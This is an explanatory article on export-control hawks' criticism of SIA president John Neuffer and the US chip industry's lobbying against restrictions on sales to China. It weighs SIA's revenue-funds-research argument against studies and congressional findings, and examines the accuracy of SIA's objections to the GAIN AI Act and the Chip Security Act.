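# Criticism of John Neuffer and the US chip industry's lobbying on export controls

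## What did John Neuffer and SIA argue, and who objected?

John Neuffer was president and chief executive of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main trade group of the American chip industry, from January 2015 to the end of September 2026. During those years the US government put more and more chips under export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods or technology abroad. Officials often refuse these licences. Neuffer spoke publicly for the industry against broad limits on sales to China. People who want tighter limits, often called export-control hawks, object to both the lobbying and the reasoning behind it. They have directed much of their criticism at individual chip companies, especially Nvidia, rather than at Neuffer or SIA.

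### The association and its president

SIA says it represents 99 percent of the US chip industry by revenue (in 2020 it said 95 percent) and nearly two-thirds of chip firms elsewhere. Its *Board of Directors* page for 2025 lists executives of twenty companies alongside Neuffer, including the chief executives of AMD, Intel, Qualcomm and Micron and the general counsel of Nvidia. Nvidia and AMD design AI chips, the processors powerful enough to train or run large AI models. Micron makes memory, while Texas Instruments and Analog Devices make simpler parts for cars and factory equipment. When Neuffer spoke of sales to China, he generally meant sales of all these products, which makes his numbers harder to apply to a rule about AI chips alone.

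Neuffer's background was in trade policy. According to the biography attached to SIA's *Written Testimony from the Semiconductor Industry Association* (2018), he spent nine years as an analyst at a Japanese research institute and more than seven at the Office of the US Trade Representative, then worked at another technology trade group before joining SIA.

SIA announced Neuffer's retirement on 28 January 2026. In the announcement, which Circuits Assembly (2026) carried, SIA credited him first with the federal incentives for building chip factories in the United States, then with research funding and trade agreements, and did not mention export controls. I-Connect007 reported that his successor, Michael Robbins, had run the trade association for drones and other uncrewed systems and is an officer in the Navy Reserve. Robbins took over on 1 October.

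### What the controls do

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It can restrict a product, a customer or a use. A company that wants to make a restricted sale applies to BIS for a licence. In the most sensitive cases, BIS applies a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses the licence unless the applicant shows good reason to grant it.

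The modern dispute began in May 2019, when BIS put Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment that bought American chips, on the Entity List along with 68 of its affiliates. Foreign organisations on the list need a licence to buy American goods. The restriction covered even ordinary commercial products, as the law firm Covington explained in *Commerce Department Adds Huawei and 68 Huawei Affiliates to Entity List* (2019), and licence applications faced a presumption of denial, as the accountants EY noted in *Huawei and affiliates added* (2019). Huawei could still buy chips made outside the United States, so in May 2020 BIS extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American technology. In August 2020 it extended the restriction again to cover chips made with American technology regardless of who designed them.

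On 7 October 2022 BIS extended its restrictions from a single company to China as a whole. The new rule required a licence to sell China AI chips above certain performance thresholds, or to sell chipmaking tools to factories there that made advanced chips. Licence applications to supply Chinese-owned factories making these chips faced a presumption of denial. The rule also barred Americans from helping any of these advanced factories without a licence.

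The 2022 rule covered a powerful chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, so designers could easily avoid the rule by slowing that link while keeping most of the computing power. In a July 2023 letter, *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi* (2023), the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked for a lower limit. BIS went further in October 2023, replacing the link-speed test with limits on total processing performance and on performance relative to the size of the chip.

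The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 was the widest of the controls, setting licensing terms for AI chips worldwide. It gave close allies easy access, capped quantities for most other countries, and continued to refuse China. The Biden administration published it a week before leaving office. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. By January 2026 President Trump had loosened policy further by approving sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, over the objections of members of Congress in a letter to the Commerce Secretary (Rep. Amo's office, 2026).

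### SIA's case

SIA's argument changed very little during this period. It argued that sales in China help fund the research that keeps American firms ahead. If Washington alone restricts those sales, it said, foreign rivals will pick them up and spend the proceeds on their own research. SIA therefore wanted controls to be narrow, coordinated with allies, and written with industry.

According to the 2018 testimony, American firms sold $66.4 billion of chips in China in 2017, a little over half of that market, and the US industry spent 18.7 percent of its revenue, nearly $36 billion, on research and development that year. At that average rate, the Chinese sales would account for about $12.4 billion of research, roughly a third of the total.

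That third does not show how much research a given control would eliminate. The $66.4 billion includes chips for the phones and personal computers that China assembles and exports, and the later rules on AI chips leave most of that trade alone. The rate is also only an average. A company that loses a dollar of Chinese revenue might cut research by nineteen cents, but it might instead cut payments to shareholders or replace the revenue by selling the same chip to somebody else. The figures do establish that China was a very large customer and that the industry spends heavily on research.

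David Isaacs, SIA's head of government affairs, gave similar figures to the Senate Finance Committee in May 2025. He said that about 70 percent of US chip sales go overseas, and that firms put about 20 percent of revenue into research and another 15 percent into capital spending such as factories (Isaacs (2025), in *Testimony of David Isaacs*). SIA uses the term "virtuous cycle" for the way foreign sales fund research, which leads to better products and more sales. It took the phrase from the Boston Consulting Group, according to EMSNow's *SIA Encourages the United States and Europe to Collaborate*.

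The argument depends mostly on the claim about foreign rivals, and SIA has described two ways they could take business from American firms. The first is that customers switch suppliers. In August 2019 Neuffer asked the Commerce Department to speed up licences for sales to Huawei that raised no security concern, particularly of items a foreign competitor could easily replace (I-Connect007's *SIA Statement Following Commerce's Announcement to Extend the Temporary General License*). If Huawei can buy an equivalent part from a supplier outside the rule, the American firm loses the sale without any harm to Huawei. The second is slower. In its comments on the October 2022 rule, which EMSNow's *SIA Comments* summarises, SIA warned that foreign manufacturers that fear the next rule may design American parts out of their products, including parts that no rule covers. It added that competitors outside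 the controls could then put more into research and overtake the American firms.

Both depend on buyers having another supplier. For memory or phone parts, they often do. For the most powerful AI chips, this is much less clear, and it can change over time. A restriction that badly hurts a Chinese buyer this year may also give a Chinese chipmaker a captive market in which to improve. Much of the disagreement between SIA and its critics is about how fast Chinese chipmakers would improve.

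SIA bases its requests on this chain of reasoning. It favors a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a short list of technologies. It wants allied governments to adopt the same controls because, according to the 2018 testimony, a restriction that binds only American companies "generally" fails to keep out technology developed elsewhere. It also wants BIS to publish major rules in draft and consult its technical advisory committees before acting. In April 2025 it asked for the revival of a dormant advisory body on export administration, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. Consultation can catch real mistakes in rules this technical, but a draft also gives Chinese buyers notice and time to stockpile.

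### Neuffer's own statements

Neuffer's criticism of the Huawei restrictions sharpened in 2020 as the rules broadened. When BIS tightened them in May, he worried about disruption to supply chains but said the rule seemed "less damaging" than the very broad approaches officials had considered before (SIA (2020)). In August, when BIS extended the restriction to commercial chips in general, he said he was "surprised and concerned" by the government's turn away from "a more narrow approach", and repeated his argument that selling non-sensitive products to China drives research in the United States (SIA (2020)).

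Neuffer was harsher on 13 January 2025, when he said the industry was "deeply disappointed" to see the AI diffusion rule "rushed out the door" days before a change of president and without meaningful input from companies (SIA (2025)). He said the rule risked lasting damage to the economy by "ceding strategic markets to our competitors". Controls on AI chips for China were already in place, and the diffusion rule added limits on sales to most of the rest of the world. His complaint about lost markets therefore had more force than it would have had against a rule confined to China, though he gave no estimate of the loss in the statement. In September 2025, Neuffer (2025) returned to the link between foreign sales and research in a letter to congressional leaders opposing the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make chip sellers serve American buyers first.

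Neuffer did not oppose export controls in principle. In the January 2025 statement he offered to help find a path that "protects national security", and in his 2020 statements he tolerated a narrower rule while fighting a broader one. SIA went a little further. In its comments on the October 2022 rule it accepted that targeted controls are necessary, and in April 2025 it called export controls "necessary tools". After the October 2023 update, SIA (2023) again recognised the need to protect national security but warned that broad, unilateral controls would send customers elsewhere. These are mostly concessions of principle, and they do not specify which sales SIA would accept Washington stopping.

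Some people outside the chip industry hold a similar view. Charles Wessner of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and that the government should pair targeted restrictions with investment at home (Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*). He has also made the revenue argument. In April 2026, S&P Global reported his warning that tighter controls without such investment could reduce American companies' research spending.

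### The critics

The critics in Congress come from both parties. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, was the first chairman of the House Select Committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois was its senior Democrat. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, succeeded Gallagher. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2023. In the Senate, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the GAIN AI Act, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts is the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. In March 2026, after prosecutors charged three people in a smuggling case, Banks and Warren jointly asked the Commerce Department to pause or reconsider licences for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China and for intermediaries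 in Southeast Asia (Senate Banking Committee (2026)).

Outside Congress, the advocacy groups include Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), whose president is Brad Carson; American Compass, a conservative economic group that Oren Cass founded; and FDD Action, the lobbying partner of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that is hawkish on China. Two analysts who appear often in the debate are Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, and Derek Scissors, who works on China at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI).

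The critics say that chip companies put sales to China ahead of national security. They also say that the industry gets facts wrong in its own favour, chiefly by exaggerating the harm a regulation would do, and that it underestimates how much the controls hold China back.

These critics were usually talking about somebody other than Neuffer. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Warren said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spent years raising his company's profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang had by then admitted to Congress that some Nvidia chips ended up in China (Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). During a lobbying dispute in July 2023, Gallagher spoke only of "some American CEOs" (Leonard and King (2023), in *Chipmaker CEOs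 head to Washington to fight restrictions on selling to China*), and McCaul named nobody that month.

ARI and American Compass accused Nvidia of making inaccurate claims. In a joint letter to the Senate, they contrasted the company's assurances that chips were not scarce with Huang's remark to investors that "Everything's sold out" (ARI, 2025).

Analysts have tended to argue with the policy more than with any lobbyist. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee in November 2025, McGuire called controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools among Washington's most powerful means of competing with China. As evidence, McGuire (2025) said that American AI chips were five times better than China's best and were produced in far greater numbers. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) blamed Washington for knowingly protecting loopholes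 that China can exploit.

Criticism of Neuffer by name is hard to find. Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi and McCaul did not mention him or SIA in their July 2023 statements, and neither did ARI and American Compass in their letter. He was the spokesman for companies whose conduct the critics attacked, so it is fair to question him about the industry's case. But that role does not make him responsible for what Huang told investors or for where Nvidia's chips went. He can fairly be held to account only for claims he made in SIA's name, such as the predictions in his September 2025 letter.

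## Does the industry put revenue ahead of national security?

### The dispute of 2023

The charge became a public quarrel in July 2023, when the Biden administration was preparing to tighten the October 2022 rule and the chief executives of Intel, Qualcomm and Nvidia planned a trip to Washington to argue against it. Leonard and King reported that the companies did not expect to block all the new limits, but saw a chance to persuade officials that these would undermine the White House's effort to repair relations with Beijing. Qualcomm got more than 60 percent of its revenue from the China region, Intel about a quarter and Nvidia about a fifth.

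On 14 July, before the chief executives arrived, Gallagher said he was alarmed that they kept pressing for weaker controls on sensitive technology, and he asked the administration to tighten the controls instead.

On 17 July, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) sided with the companies. Its *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors* (2023) asked the administration to "refrain from further restrictions" until officials had consulted industry and outside experts more fully. It argued that national security requires a strong chip industry, and that losing access to China would undercut the subsidies Congress had approved a year earlier to strengthen that industry. SIA also wanted officials to apply its usual tests, such as whether a rule was narrow and coordinated with allies. Those are reasonable tests of how a rule is drafted, but none of them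 covers whether the rule keeps anything useful from the Chinese military, which is the first thing an export-control hawk would want to know.

McCaul replied the next day, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Statement Ahead of Chip CEOs Efforts to Stop U.S. Export Controls* (2023). He told the White House to put "national security ahead of commercial interests". He did not directly accuse the executives of doing the opposite, though the title of the release links his demand to their lobbying.

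In their 28 July letter to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi asked for a lower limit on link speed. They also asked her to consider stopping Chinese firms from using cloud services to rent computing power they could not buy. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Administration Must Strengthen Export Controls to Maintain "Technological Edge" Over Chinese Military* (2023), Gallagher said he wanted rules that neither Chinese engineers nor "creative K Street lawyering" could undermine. K Street, in Washington, is associated with lobbyists, but Gallagher named no firm or association.

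In September, Gallagher wanted to meet SIA to argue that the controls should extend to less advanced AI chips and more chipmaking tools, according to a single unnamed source cited by Reuters (Nellis, 2023). He also planned to discuss American investment in Chinese chip firms and his fear that China would flood the American market with cheap chips for cars and washing machines and drive US makers out of business. SIA's members might have shared that last concern. Scheduling conflicts postponed the meeting, and SIA declined to comment.

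BIS tightened the rule in October, so the companies lost the main argument. Their lobbying may still have softened or delayed the rule, but that is hard for anyone outside the administration to judge.

In January 2024 the Select Committee asked the chief executives of Intel, Nvidia and Micron to testify, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Select Committee Seeks Testimony From 3 Chipmakers*. The stated subject was the challenges facing their industry, a much milder framing than Gallagher's the previous summer. Micron had a complaint against Beijing, which had restricted sales of the company's products.

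### What SIA spends on lobbying

SIA must report its lobbying expenses to Congress every quarter. It reported $370,000 for the first quarter of 2023, just before the dispute (SIA, 2023); $400,000 for the third quarter of 2024 (SIA, 2024); $500,000 for the first quarter of 2025 (SIA, 2025); and $450,000 for the first quarter of 2026 (SIA, 2026). At that pace, it spends about $2 million a year.

SIA's reported lobbying total is an upper limit on what SIA itself spends lobbying on export controls. The 2026 filing covers nine subject areas, including skilled immigration, taxes, research funding and rules on industrial chemicals, and SIA does not report how much it spends on each. The total excludes what Nvidia, Intel and other members spend on their own lobbyists.

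The filings show more about which issues SIA focuses on than about its budget. In early 2023, SIA described its work on export controls in general terms. By early 2026, it also named eight bills, including the GAIN AI Act and the Chip Security Act, the second of which would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted. Listing a bill doesn't show whether SIA supported or opposed it, although Neuffer's letter of September 2025 had already made SIA's position on the GAIN AI Act clear.

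### "Selling the Forges of the Future"

The most detailed evidence for the charge concerns the companies that make chipmaking tools, not SIA or Nvidia. The government controls exports of these tools separately from chips. In October 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP published *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the result of an eleven-month bipartisan investigation under Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi.

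The committee asked the five largest toolmakers for sales data for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and the first part of 2025. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research are American, ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. Together they have an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the market. All five cooperated. The committee assumed their numbers were accurate and added corporate records and public sources. During its investigation, it gave each company summaries of the relevant findings for comment.

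Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025). That was 39 percent of the companies' combined revenue, with China's share ranging from 36 percent at ASML and Applied Materials to 44 percent at Tokyo Electron. State-owned enterprises accounted for 69 percent of the sales to China. Moolenaar said the companies were "growing their profits at the expense of U.S. national security".

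The committee did not examine whether any sale broke the law, and it accused nobody of a violation. Most Chinese factories could buy tools for older chips, and many tools that work for both older and advanced chips, without a licence. When companies needed a licence, they often got one. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker filed 196 applications to supply SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, or its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22. Another toolmaker filed 66 over a similar period, of which BIS approved 39 and denied five. SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020, but on lenient terms, and the approved tools were very likely not the advanced ones. Still, it is hard to blame a company for putting revenue first when the office responsible for security has reviewed and approved its application.

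A rough estimate from the committee's figures is that companies Washington had already restricted accounted for about $5 billion, or 13 percent, of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024. ASML and Tokyo Electron made more than four-fifths of those sales, and in most cases they did not need American permission. The three American companies' sales to restricted customers fell by 56 percent between 2022 and 2024.

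Lam Research's sales to companies already under restriction fell by about $900 million from 2023 to 2024, while its sales to all the companies that Washington had restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suggested that Lam "may have" redirected business to new factories that were standing in for the restricted ones. A toolmaker that simply filled every lawful order would show the same pattern, because the new factories were the ones placing orders. Either way, Lam sold as much as the rules allowed. Toolmakers in general seem to do the same, and the committee more or less accepted this when it wrote that governments must restrict the sales if the companies will not.

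One finding supports SIA's warning that American companies would lose sales to foreign rivals. As American toolmakers sold less to restricted Chinese companies, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their sales to such companies.

SIA wanted Washington to hold back until allies agreed to matching controls, but the committee wanted it to press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt them. If they refused, the committee wanted Washington to apply American rules to their machines anyway, on the ground that the machines contain chips made with American technology. The broadest of its nine recommendations would extend the countrywide ban to tools for a middle range of chips, less advanced than those the 2022 rule covers. Others would extend restrictions automatically to the affiliates of listed chipmakers, track the location of exported tools, stop the export of key components to Chinese toolmakers,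 give BIS more money and reward whistleblowers. The committee acknowledged that its proposals would cause short-term losses and asked that toolmakers in all the allied countries share them equally.

### Does revenue from China pay for security?

SIA represents companies that sell to China, so it has an interest in looser rules. It may still be right about what those sales pay for, since people with money at stake often know the business better than anyone else. But its interest is a good reason to check the claim against figures from another source, which is hard because SIA commissioned the best-known study.

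That study, *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*, is by Varas and Varadarajan (2020) of the Boston Consulting Group, which took sole responsibility for the analysis. Their argument is worth considering even for someone who cares only about security. The Defense Department accounts for about 1 percent of the American chip industry's revenue, yet its weapons depend on the industry's products. Commercial customers therefore pay for most of the research that benefits the military. American chip firms spent $39 billion on research in 2018, almost twice as much as the rest of the world combined. Chinese device makers accounted for $49 billion, or 22 percent, of these firms' revenue that year.

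To estimate what restrictions would cost, the consultants divided the chip market into 32 product lines and asked how easily Chinese buyers could replace the American supplier in each. If a foreign supplier already had at least 10 percent of the world market, they assumed that buyers would replace between half and all of their American parts. If American firms held more than 90 percent of the market, they assumed no replacement. They concluded that established alternatives existed for about 73 percent of Chinese demand.

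Varas and Varadarajan then made forecasts for two scenarios over three to five years. In the first, the Entity List restrictions of the time stayed in place and other Chinese companies began to avoid American parts as a precaution. In the second, Washington banned American chip companies from selling to any Chinese customer. The table compares both forecasts with figures that SIA published later.

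| | 2018 | Forecast if the restrictions stayed | Forecast under a full ban | SIA's later figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US share of world chip sales | 48% | 40% | 30% | "nearly half" (2025) |
| US chip companies' revenue | $226 billion | $190 billion | $143 billion | $258 billion (2021) |

The revenue figure comes from *The Growing Challenge of Semiconductor Design Leadership* (2022), by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, and the market share comes from the association's *2025 SIA Factbook* (2025). Worldwide sales by companies of all countries have since risen sharply, to a record $791.7 billion in 2025, according to Circuits Assembly's *Global Semiconductor Sales Jump 25.6% in 2025*. Sales reached $403 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, and Neuffer said he expected more than $1.5 trillion for the year, according to Circuits Assembly's *Global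 Semiconductor Sales Jump 35% in Second Quarter* (2026). In June 2026, chip sales in China were 112 percent higher than a year before.

The most alarming forecast was never tested, because it assumed a full ban that never happened. That ban would have covered every kind of chip, from phone parts to memory, including chips for foreign manufacturers that assemble their products in China. The actual controls have left most of that trade alone, so these numbers don't prove that SIA raised a false alarm. SIA's supporters could even say that warnings like this one helped prevent the ban.

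The AI boom also makes it hard to measure any revenue that American chip companies lost because of the controls. Sales of logic chips, the category that includes AI processors, grew by nearly 40 percent in 2025, and American companies design most of the AI processors in demand worldwide. Their revenue could rise that much even if the controls cost them billions in sales. Market share is a better test than revenue because it removes the effect of general growth, but it is still affected by the AI boom, which favours American firms. The right comparison is with an American industry that had the same boom without the controls, which nobody can observe.

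The milder forecast is a fairer test because the Entity List restrictions stayed in place and Washington added many more, but the forecast did poorly. Varas and Varadarajan expected American firms to lose eight points of market share, with most of the damage coming within two or three years. By SIA's own account, those firms still had nearly half the market in 2025. Part of the error may come from assuming that all sales to listed companies would stop, when BIS licensed some of them. The boom must also explain part of it. Even so, a loss of eight points should have been noticeable, so this is moderate evidence that the study overestimated how quickly Chinese customers would leave.

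The study is also least useful for the products now in dispute. American firms held more than 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, so by the study's own rule Chinese buyers had no ready substitute. The consultants warned that large customers were starting to design their own chips, so that lead might not last. But their estimate of lost sales under the milder forecast came from products that Chinese buyers could get elsewhere, which makes it a poor guide to the effects of a rule confined to AI chips.

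The security argument depends on lost revenue leading to less research. For the milder forecast, the consultants calculated that research spending would fall by at least $5 billion a year, or 13 percent. They assumed that companies would keep spending the same fraction of revenue on research, but a company that loses Chinese sales may cut something else. SIA's 2018 figures have the same weakness.

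Better evidence on costs comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of New York working paper by economists with no client in the industry. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers were put on one of BIS's restricted lists with firms of similar size in the same industry that had no such customer. The affected suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 percent more than would otherwise be expected, an average loss of $857 million each and $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell. They dropped other Chinese customers too, probably for fear that goods would reach the restricted ones, and did not find replacements at home or in friendly countries over the next three years.

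This is good evidence for SIA's claim that export controls harm American companies. Revenue also rose at foreign firms that supplied the same Chinese customers. Some toolmakers' executives had been less worried. The Select Committee quoted Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, as saying that if China were shut out, somebody would build the factories elsewhere after perhaps "a temporary hiccup". KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, made a similar point. They may be right about tools, since a chip factory needs the same machines wherever it is, but the economists' result suggests that other American suppliers may not be able to move their sales so easily.

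But Crosignani and colleagues did not find the downward spiral that the consultants feared. Capital spending, which pays for factories and equipment, did not fall significantly, which the economists took to mean that the controls had not changed the companies' long-term opportunities much. A drop in share price is a loss to shareholders but need not reduce research. The study also covers suppliers of many kinds of goods to listed Chinese companies, so it does not isolate the chip industry or measure the countrywide rules on AI chips. Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* used the $130 billion as an argument against a bill about AI chips, which goes beyond what the economists measured.

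They also did not try to estimate the value of what the controls achieve. They cite theoretical work in which a leading power gains from such restrictions even though its own companies lose. If that is the case here, the controls could be worth having even if SIA is right about how much its members lost.

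## Were SIA's objections to the two chip bills accurate?

SIA made several claims about what the GAIN AI Act and the Chip Security Act would do, and supporters of the bills disputed most of them. These claims are easier to check than forecasts about the industry's future, because anyone can read the bills.

### The GAIN AI Act

In September 2025 the sponsors of the GAIN AI Act were trying to attach their rule giving US buyers priority to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. A measure that reaches that bill's final text is almost certain to become law. On 5 September Neuffer wrote to the leaders of both houses for the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), asking them to leave the GAIN AI Act out. Four days later ARI and American Compass asked the Senate to keep it in.

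One disagreement was about whether AI chips were scarce. Neuffer wrote that the bill's requirements were "not necessary to ensure an adequate supply" for American AI. That is more cautious than Nvidia's denial of any meaningful shortage, the claim ARI and American Compass attacked. They cited Huang's "sold out" remark and pointed out that in late 2024 buyers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then its newest, about 12 months ahead. Factories also had limited capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, and some analysts expected that bottleneck to last through 2028.

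The case against a shortage rested mostly on assurances from Nvidia and the administration, which both wanted to keep exporting. In *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell called the shortage "a problem that does not exist". He cited Nvidia's statement that it never deprives American customers, and a July 2025 remark by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. Huang had his own reason to tell investors that demand was strong, but the long waits for Blackwell support his remark, and the best chips were probably scarce.

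Sales to China did not necessarily cause the wait. ARI and American Compass argued that the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, used the same kinds of memory and the same packaging lines as the chips Americans wanted. The argument is sensible, but they did not estimate how many American orders the H20 delayed. Neuffer could have been right that the bill would do little for American supply even if Nvidia was wrong about the shortage.

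He was on firmer ground, though not entirely firm, when he wrote that it would be "virtually impossible" for sellers to comply. The Congressional Record prints the bill as Banks and Warren submitted it, as Senate amendment 3714. (Neuffer was writing about a later package and a House version, so some details may have differed.) A company that wanted a licence to sell to China would have had to do the following:

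- post the offer where Americans could see it, including the price and quantity;
- wait at least 15 business days, and give preference to any American who asked to buy on those terms;
- certify that it had no backlog of American requests for that chip or a comparable one, and that it could not foresee the sale creating a backlog or reducing production capacity for Americans;
- certify that it was not giving foreign buyers better terms.

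If the company could not certify all this, BIS had to refuse the licence.

Neuffer objected that any American could hold up an export indefinitely by signalling interest. The 15-day step required more than that, because an American had to ask to buy at the posted price. But he did identify a real problem with the backlog test, which had no time limit. Many of these chips are made to order over several months, so even a seller with plenty of capacity has unfilled orders. If every unfilled order counted as a backlog, nobody could ever certify.

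ARI and American Compass replied, again to Nvidia, that if chips were not scarce, sellers could easily serve American buyers and then export the rest. It is therefore hard to argue both that supply is ample and that certification is impossible. Whether the reply works depends on the meaning of "backlog". The amendment left that to BIS, giving it 90 days to write guidance, but Neuffer treated the worst reading of this vague term as the only one. BIS might have counted only orders running later than the normal delivery time. Under that reading, a seller could have certified in a slack market. In the market of August 2025 it probably couldn't have done so for the most sought-after chips, but the purpose of the bill was to stop those exports while Americans waited.

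He was right that sellers would have to reveal confidential business information. Any American, including the seller's competitors, could have seen the price and quantity of a planned sale.

The two letters describe the bill's geographic reach differently, and each fits one part of the amendment. Neuffer wrote that the bill would extend restrictions to "more than 140 new countries", while ARI and American Compass wrote that it "only targets countries of concern" and placed no restrictions on exports to partners and allies. Under one part, companies would have needed a licence to export an advanced chip to any country outside three groups listed in the export regulations. The amendment gives no count, but that leaves most of the world, so Neuffer's number is plausible. The other part, a duty to serve Americans first, was much narrower. It applied to countries under a comprehensive US arms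 embargo, such as China, and to any country that the Director of National Intelligence judged to be hosting, or intending to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country.

A company selling to Kenya, for example, would have needed a licence but would not normally have had to offer the chips to Americans first. Neuffer blurred this distinction when he wrote that the wider reach would have "the effect of controlling allocations and shipping schedules". ARI and American Compass were wrong to say that partners faced no restrictions, because a licence requirement is a restriction even if BIS grants every application. Neuffer's related warning about chips for gaming consoles is also plausible, because the amendment defined an advanced chip mainly by its performance and had no separate exemption for consumer products.

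Howell's broader complaint was that the bill was protectionist. He argued that it would ration older chips that Chinese customers could otherwise buy, and that the licensing paperwork would slow deliveries to everyone. He has a point about the purpose, since the certification covered whether an American was waiting for the chip, not what the Chinese buyer would do with it. But the sponsors also included an ordinary security measure in the amendment, a statement that US policy should be to deny export licences for the most powerful AI chips.

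The White House sided with the industry. David Sacks, its AI and crypto adviser, urged Senate Republicans to drop the GAIN AI Act. Akin reported that the administration was concerned the bill would undermine a strategy of flooding world markets with American chips and conflict with recent chip deals with China. That opposition mattered politically, but it is weak evidence about whether Neuffer had read the bill correctly, because an administration that wanted more exports would have disliked the bill even when accurately described.

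The Senate passed its NDAA, which included the GAIN AI Act, on 9 October 2025. *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage* said small businesses and startups would no longer have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants". The House version had no matching provision, and Congress left the bill out of the final law that December, as Neuffer had asked. He had given no figures for his most dramatic prediction, that the bill would "irreparably harm global demand for U.S. chips", and nobody could test it because the bill did not become law.

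### Can a seller check where a chip is?

The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. Eight House members introduced it on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored the Senate version. Exporters would have to check where their chips are and tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere unauthorised or that someone had tampered with the check.

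In July 2025, SIA and six other technology trade groups signed a letter opposing the bill. They objected that nobody had tested the technology worldwide or against people trying to defeat it, and they wanted the government's standards institute to study it before Congress required anything. On 2 March 2026 Neuffer called the bill's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Supporters usually have in mind location verification by signal timing. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip answers, and the server measures the round-trip time. Nothing travels faster than light, so that time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

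If the answer comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip is within about 1,500 km of the server. Light travels at roughly two-thirds of that speed in optical fibre, so the limit is about 1,000 km if the signal went by fibre all the way. The real distance is normally shorter still, because cables don't run straight and equipment along the route delays the signal.

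A 10-millisecond response is useful if the server is in Singapore, because the Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km away and the chip can't be there. The same response to a server in Hanoi proves very little, because southern China is well within range. Combining results from several servers in different places gives a better estimate. In TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*, the former engineer Tim Fist expected the method to identify the country. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, promises accuracy to about 50 miles. At fibre speed, a signal travels that distance and back in about 0.8 milliseconds, so the server would have to be close by and the chip would have to respond almost at once.

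A slow answer may mean that the chip is in China or that the network is busy. Someone trying to cheat can add delay but can't remove it, so a smuggled chip cannot easily appear closer to the server than it is. This assumes that the answer comes from that chip, so a secret key inside the chip must sign it. If smugglers can extract the key, a computer near the server can answer in the chip's place.

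Timing also cannot show who is using a chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the bill, notes that a server in Singapore might belong to Google or to a Chinese shell company. A chip could pass every location check while a restricted company rents it over the internet. A chip without a connection can't respond to a check, though the missing response might prompt an inspection.

### Was it "potentially infeasible"?

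Most of the evidence on whether chips can be tracked goes against Neuffer. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, said in 2025 that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Google uses similar tracking, according to The Decoder's *Lawmakers in the US support mandatory tracking of AI chip exports*. The Action Fund says prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 and quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

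The bill also allows for sites where timing can't work. The trade groups had objected that many data centres are "air-gapped", meaning cut off from the internet, but the bill accepts on-site audits, or certifications from an American-based company that controls the chips. These may be tedious, but checking chips against a list of serial numbers is not new or untested.

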